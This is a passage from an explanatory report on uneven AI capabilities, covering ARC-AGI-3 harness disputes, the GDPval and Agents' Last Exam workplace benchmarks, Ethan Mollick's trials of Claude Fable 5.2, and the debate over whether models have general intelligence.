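Extra reasoning helped greatly with mathematics and symbols but usually did little for vision. Averaged over all 18 models, it raised the score by 28.5 points for following strict constraints and by 1.9 points for counting objects. Gemini 4 Carbon's vision score rose by about three points, which is equivalent to fewer than two of the 51 vision families, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen's fell from 62.1 to 47.9.

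People and models found different questions difficult. On the 315 candidate questions, people were least accurate on mathematics and symbols (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%). On the questions kept in the exam, the models' accuracy ranged from 98% on mathematics and symbols to 83% on vision. These percentages come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. The questions that all four people got right were no easier for the models than those that only three got right.

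School exams give a similar result. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranks eighteen Vietnamese exams by students' average marks and again by those of several models, and finds no significant correlation between the rankings. Students did worst on the 2025 mathematics exam, averaging 4.78 out of 10, while Qwen3.5-27B got full marks. Eighteen exams are too few to rule out a modest correlation, but people's sense of difficulty is evidently a poor guide to where these models will fail.

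### Games without instructions

The exam's questions tell the model what to do, but in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the player has to find out. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model receives at each step a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each with a number for one of 16 colours, and a list of permitted actions. The model isn't told which cells form an object, what the actions do or how to win, so it has to experiment, form a theory of the rules and plan its moves.

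The score compares the number of actions the model needs for each level with the number needed by people playing the game for the first time. A model gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that people could reliably solve the games within a limited number of actions, while the AI systems of the time struggled without a lot of supporting software.

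*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) contrasts the fixed puzzles of two earlier versions with the new interactive format. The best competition score on the second version rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. The best verified score rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol held the record. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

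The two Astra scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference to Astra's score. At a medium reasoning setting, Astra scored 98.4% with the adapter and 38.6% with the standard harness.

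OpenAI had complained about this in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its harness as a standard set-up that makes comparisons between companies fair. People playing these games remember why they made their last move, so letting a model keep its reasoning seems closer to how people play, though the standard harness is still the better way to compare models.

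Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%. Smaller models are far behind. In ARC Prize's November results, Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.8%. Evidently, a model that does well on fixed puzzles won't necessarily do well at games, even though both require working out unfamiliar rules.

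The best scores show that a model can learn the rules of a new game by experimenting. But some of the games are public, and a developer could train a model on many similar ones, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the skill came from practice. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the result impressive and said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

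### Four explanations for the uneven results

One common explanation for jaggedness is that models don't keep learning after training. Their weights stay fixed while people use them, so whatever a model learns in one conversation is lost unless something saves it as text. This helps explain the low ARC-AGI-3 scores in July, when the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action.

Saved text can make up for much of this within a single game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tests a game's rules with short bursts of actions and writes the results to files, including the ideas it has ruled out. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open Qwen model on limited hardware, without training the model's weights on the test games. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and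 check its predictions against what happened. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, they reached 99% on the public games, though they reran low-scoring games with the second model and kept the better result.

None of this shows that a model can retain a skill and use it in a different game a month later, as a person might. But a lack of lasting learning can't explain why models miscount the mugs, because each exam question is self-contained. It may explain why they repeat the mistake, since a model that has been told about the hidden mug won't look for it in a new conversation, as a person would the next time.

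Misread images better explain most of the exam's errors. A model that misreads a picture will usually reach the same wrong answer however carefully it reasons, which fits the small gains from extra reasoning. Some of the same models do extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, where they receive the grid as numbers and don't have to interpret a photograph. The weakness also seems to be shrinking. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 tries right in 30.5% of vision families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 62.4%.

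Models also fail at easy questions in plain text, which poor vision cannot explain. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy, the first author of the HANS study, and four colleagues offered an explanation based on autoregression, which means predicting each token from the ones before it. They argued that a model trained this way will do better when the task is common or the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the likelihood should make no difference. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A 2024 follow-up found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did much better on such tasks but still showed the same tendency.

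The exam's results provide some evidence of this too. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, much as ChatGPT kept recommending the usual switch in altered Monty Hall puzzles. Extra reasoning also greatly improved results on questions with strict constraints, which fits because these questions require the model to avoid the answer it would most naturally write. But likely wording can explain only a small part of the exam's errors, and Kelly and colleagues did not measure how probable each question or answer was.

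The remaining explanation is thin training coverage. People seldom write down how many mugs in a photograph lack steam, or the colour of the third letter in each word of a sign, so a model may have had little practice at such things. Gaps in coverage can be very small, as with the 15-puzzle model that solved scrambled boards but not nearly solved ones. Thin coverage could therefore still explain the failures, even though a model that fails one question in a family usually gets the other three right. Partly hidden objects could be one such gap, since they were involved in 16% of the failures the judge examined.

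A model might misread crowded pictures because it trained on too few of them, so the exam can't distinguish weak vision from thin training coverage. Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes extra labelled pictures of overlapping objects. If the model trained on the extra pictures then counted mugs correctly but still misread crossing arrows, coverage of each kind of picture would matter more than any general weakness in vision.

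## Paid work in many occupations, and the dispute over the word general

Most benchmarks consist of questions with short answers that a program can check. Paid work usually produces something longer, such as a contract, a budget or an edited film, and the worker often has to choose the method and find the relevant facts among many files. Two large studies tested whether models' breadth extends to this kind of work, and their results seem to conflict. In one, published in September 2025, the best of seven models matched or beat experienced professionals nearly half the time. In the other, the best system as of June 2026 fully completed fewer than a quarter of its tasks.

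### GDPval: comparing a model's work with a professional's

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI tested models on tasks from 44 occupations. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector they chose up to five occupations with the highest total wages, counting only those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists lawyers, software developers, registered nurses, film editors, private detectives and concierges among the 44.

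Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work, and other experts reviewed each task about five times. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished work. The work takes an expert seven hours on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one of these tasks, a request for a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The plan has to include dozens of simple details. It must show five musicians with their microphones, amplifiers and loudspeakers, number every input and output, and put the drummer's loudspeaker at about the ten o'clock position.

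Experts from the same occupation ranked unlabeled work from the model and the professional on the published tasks. Each comparison took over an hour. The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, was rated as good as or better than the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, so the graders preferred the professional's work slightly more than half the time.

The comparison was not perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time. Presentation also affected the judgments. Claude did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work, partly by looking at images of the finished pages, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

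Later models do better. TeamDay's *Knowledge Work Disruption* gives a score of 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis has since run the tasks on much newer models, but it compares them with one another, not with professionals. It uses Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The gaps between these three are well within the margin of error. By the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5 would beat the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rated 1600, in about 82% of comparisons.

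### Agents' Last Exam: finishing whole projects

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) gave models longer projects in *Agents' Last Exam*. The researchers, led from the University of California, Berkeley, divided computer-based work into 55 fields, guided by a US government list of occupations. More than 250 specialists contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks to complete. The collection has 1,490 tasks, and the researchers keep about 90% of them private to limit contamination.

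The model works as an agent, taking a series of actions on its own. It gets a virtual computer with professional software, where it can click, type, write programs and edit files. One of the researchers' examples is to rebuild an existing game in the program RPG Maker, so that a script can compare the new maps and characters with the originals.

Programs do most of the grading. In many tasks, the work must meet a basic condition to earn any credit. For instance, a cutting path that would make a machine tool collide with something scores zero, however accurate the rest of the path is. The *pass rate* counts only tasks with full credit, while the *average score* includes partial credit.

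The best system in the paper, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, passed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest group, 22.7% of a group covering all 55 fields, and none of the 38 hardest tasks. Later results come from Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of the centre behind the test, and from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, a page by a company that helps fund the test.

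| Model | Pass rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | about 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 53.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2 |

The first average is an estimate from the scores for the three groups. The set of public tasks has also changed. The original had 152 tasks, and Snorkel AI lists 147 beside its leaderboard and 122 for version 1.1, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

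### Why the results differ so much

The scoring rule explains much of the gap. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports an average score of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, but the model's pass rate is 34.2%. Even on the tasks it did not pass, Claude Opus 5.5 earned about 40% of the available credit on average. The age of the models can't explain the gap, because the Berkeley researchers tested newer ones.

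GDPval is also more forgiving. A model can win with flawed work if the professional's work is worse, whereas in Agents' Last Exam it has to meet every requirement. Nobody has reported how many of the Berkeley projects a second specialist would pass under the same rules, so 38% could be well below a professional's level or close to it.

Without human scores for comparison, a score of 37% on accounting tasks might be taken for a sign of incompetence. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) had 12 junior accountants do simplified versions of tasks from an accounting benchmark. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 got full marks in all 20 attempts and never needed more than ten minutes. The study is too small to rank people and models in general, and Barton works for Mercor, a company that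 recruits experts for AI developers.

Models that succeed on short, well-defined tasks can still fail at other work that accountants and analysts do. Snorkel AI also lists MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets. The best agent listed, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, passes 15.8% of them.

Project length probably matters too, since a project that takes a specialist several days has more chances to go wrong than one that takes seven hours. Sun and colleagues stopped each run after five hours, but this limit had little effect because only 3.8% of runs reached it.

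The two tests also require different tools and different amounts of initiative. GDPval supplies the full context in the prompt and its files, and it leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software, unwritten know-how or conversations with other people. It also doesn't let models revise their work after feedback. In Agents' Last Exam, 34% of the public tasks mainly require software with a graphical interface, but the agents seldom used it and tried to use scripts instead. When Sun and colleagues classified the failures of one system, about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They attribute the failures more to a lack of specialist knowledge than to difficulty using the tools.

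The choice of tasks is harder to compare. Sun and colleagues estimate that GDPval covers only 16 of their 55 fields, using a classification that a language model helped to make. But their fields and GDPval's 44 occupations are different units, so the counts alone don't show which study is broader. Both studies leave out physical work. The Berkeley researchers formed their hardest group from projects that most agents fail completely, so scores near zero there are unsurprising.

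Performance varied widely between fields. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both averaged roughly 55 to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, but less than 25% in education. Sun and colleagues think this is partly because training covers work close to programming much better than other professions, but they did not measure this coverage. Although Zhu found no separate economic factor in benchmark scores, a model's overall standing is evidently only a limited guide to which projects it can finish.

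Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that a test of work need not cover the whole economy, because AI revenue will come mainly from a few fields where advanced models pay for themselves. Their test includes chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. When they released the test in early November, the best model scored 12%. GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by the end of the month, although Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it bad at software engineering. The choice of fields makes sense for predicting revenue, but the test is a poor measure of breadth as a result.

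### One experienced user's judgement

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about using AI, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its public release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked whether the model is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He answered "almost", and calls the result "Jagged AGI".

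He gave the model several large jobs with little instruction. It turned a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, though he knew of no public instructions for this. It read the code of two programs that control the keyboard to learn how the device worked, then wrote six games that ran on the first try.

Mollick also told the model to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which water and park projects local governments are planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce sample issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of business students after a semester's work. But he stopped the experiment before the business opened, partly because he feared it would give customers a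 poor product for their money. The experiment therefore shows only that the model can plan a business.

The third job was to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the result, and he thinks the work would have taken people months. But the first version, though accurate, was dull, and the second was a childish game. The model also explained poems confidently without taking into account what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

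One person chose and judged these few tasks, and no human did the same work for comparison. The tasks are still useful because they were open-ended, unlike GDPval's, and developers are unlikely to have trained for anything resembling the keyboard or the Auden course as a whole. Mollick thinks the remaining unevenness no longer consists of simple errors. That fits his examples better than Humanity's First Exam, in which the same model still misread pictures that most people find easy.

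### The case that models already have general intelligence

Some researchers think models passed the threshold before any of this. In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. The four come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. They start from a common informal definition, by which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can.

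Their argument runs from behaviour to its explanation. Nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand something. We infer it from what they say and do, and no single test is decisive, but the evidence adds up. Chen and colleagues hold that the same reasoning should apply to machines. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes how they sort the evidence into three tiers:

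- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

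They concluded that models had reached the first two tiers, and that the third is a higher standard than we apply to any individual person. Since then, models have settled well-known open problems in mathematics, such as the unit distance conjecture, so the third tier no longer looks out of reach in that subject.

One objection is that language models have no body. Chen and colleagues, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. They add that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story, a philosopher commenting on that page, argues that if the definition is about the tasks humans can do, and some of those involve controlling a body, then a bodiless alien could be intelligent without meeting it.

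Another objection is that models need far more data than a child does. Chen and colleagues reply by comparing two equally good chess masters, one who took ten years to reach that level and one who took a single year. Their comparison answers the objection if intelligence means the abilities a system has now, but not if it means how readily a system acquires new ones, because the faster learner would presumably also master the next game sooner.

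### Disagreements that experiments could settle

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has held the second view since 2019. As Krakauer summarises it, benchmarks measure skill, and a developer with enough training data can train a system to be skilled without giving it any general ability to reason.

Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted by OpenAI, said that GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games marked a large advance in how efficiently a model learns. The results counter the claim that language models can't pick up unfamiliar rules quickly. But judging whether the model meets Chollet's criterion also requires knowing how much it had practised on similar games, which only the developer can check.

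Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, argues in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that training on the public web made models far more general than earlier systems, because the web covers so many subjects. After developers had used most of that text, progress became piecemeal. To improve a model in one area of finance or medicine, they find or generate data on that area, then clean and rephrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it can practise. Ng thinks people learn a wider range of tasks from much less practice, though he grants that models generalise to a limited degree.

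He gives no measurements, but developers' accounts support him. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's professional skills partly to "targeted training for professional environments". When it introduced GDPval, OpenAI also reported that further training had improved an experimental version of GPT-5's results on the test. These statements show that companies train models for professional work, but not how much of a model's ability in any one profession depends on practice in that profession.

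A company could test this with a larger version of the FLAN experiment. It would train one model on practice tasks from every profession and another on the same tasks minus those from one profession, such as accountancy, and then give both models accounting work. The second model should do much worse if Ng is right, but only slightly worse if skills such as reading a long file and checking one's own work transfer easily. Like the FLAN experiment, this would test the effect of the later training, not of pretraining.

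Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro also wrote a reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects that Chen and colleagues confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. This too is largely a question of fact. Results from Agents' Last Exam partly support him. GPT-5.5 passed 82% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work, but only 24% of the Berkeley projects. The rise to 38% within a few months suggests that the shortfall is not fixed. More tests with private tasks and human scores would show how much of it remains.

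### Disagreements about the word

Other disputes would continue even if everyone agreed on every score. In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and language models as comparable black boxes. In Vannacci's view, human intelligence is a natural phenomenon and the source of our concept of intelligence. We don't fully understand what produces it, so we have no rival explanation for what people do. Engineers built language models, and we know that these models work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci holds that this mechanism explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence, and that establishing general intelligence would require behaviour the mechanism cannot fully account for.

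Vannacci is right that we know more about how a model came to exist than we could learn from its answers alone. But we can know a model's training objective without knowing how it does a task. Attribution graphs explain only some of a model's answers, and Leon Bergen, one of the four people Vannacci criticises, says that researchers do not understand why these systems succeeded. Vannacci's condition also seems impossible to meet. Everything a program does follows from its code, weights and inputs, so under it no behaviour could count as evidence.

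The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more modest version of the point in the comments on Daily Nous. An enormous table that listed a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Behaviour alone is therefore not enough to establish intelligence. On this view, we have to infer the best explanation of the behaviour from everything we know about the system, including research into how it works. Language models are not such tables, since they can apply a method to new numbers and prove theorems that nobody had proved, but Maudlin would still want to know whether they do it in a way that resembles human thinking. How close the resemblance must be depends on what we mean by intelligence.

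Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the disagreement to functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mind is what it does, not what it is made of. People who accept functionalism will find Chen and colleagues' evidence relevant in a way that people who reject it will not. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself, and also criticizes Chen and colleagues for switching from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms meant the same thing.

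One way to avoid arguments over the word "general" is to fix a definition and calculate a score. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, and weighted each at 10%. They tested two models that are now well out of date. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

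The score shows which abilities a model lacks, but weighting them equally is a choice. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for memory would score 90%, even though it could never learn a job. A list of human abilities may also not suit language models, since Ilić and Gignac could not fit factors from a theory of such abilities to models' benchmark scores. Mollick's definition leaves out hearing, physical work and dealing with people, so the same model could meet his definition and fail Hendrycks and colleagues', or the reverse.

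The choice of definition can have legal consequences. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025 gave Microsoft special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. A panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, and the panel would need to define AGI before test scores could help it decide.
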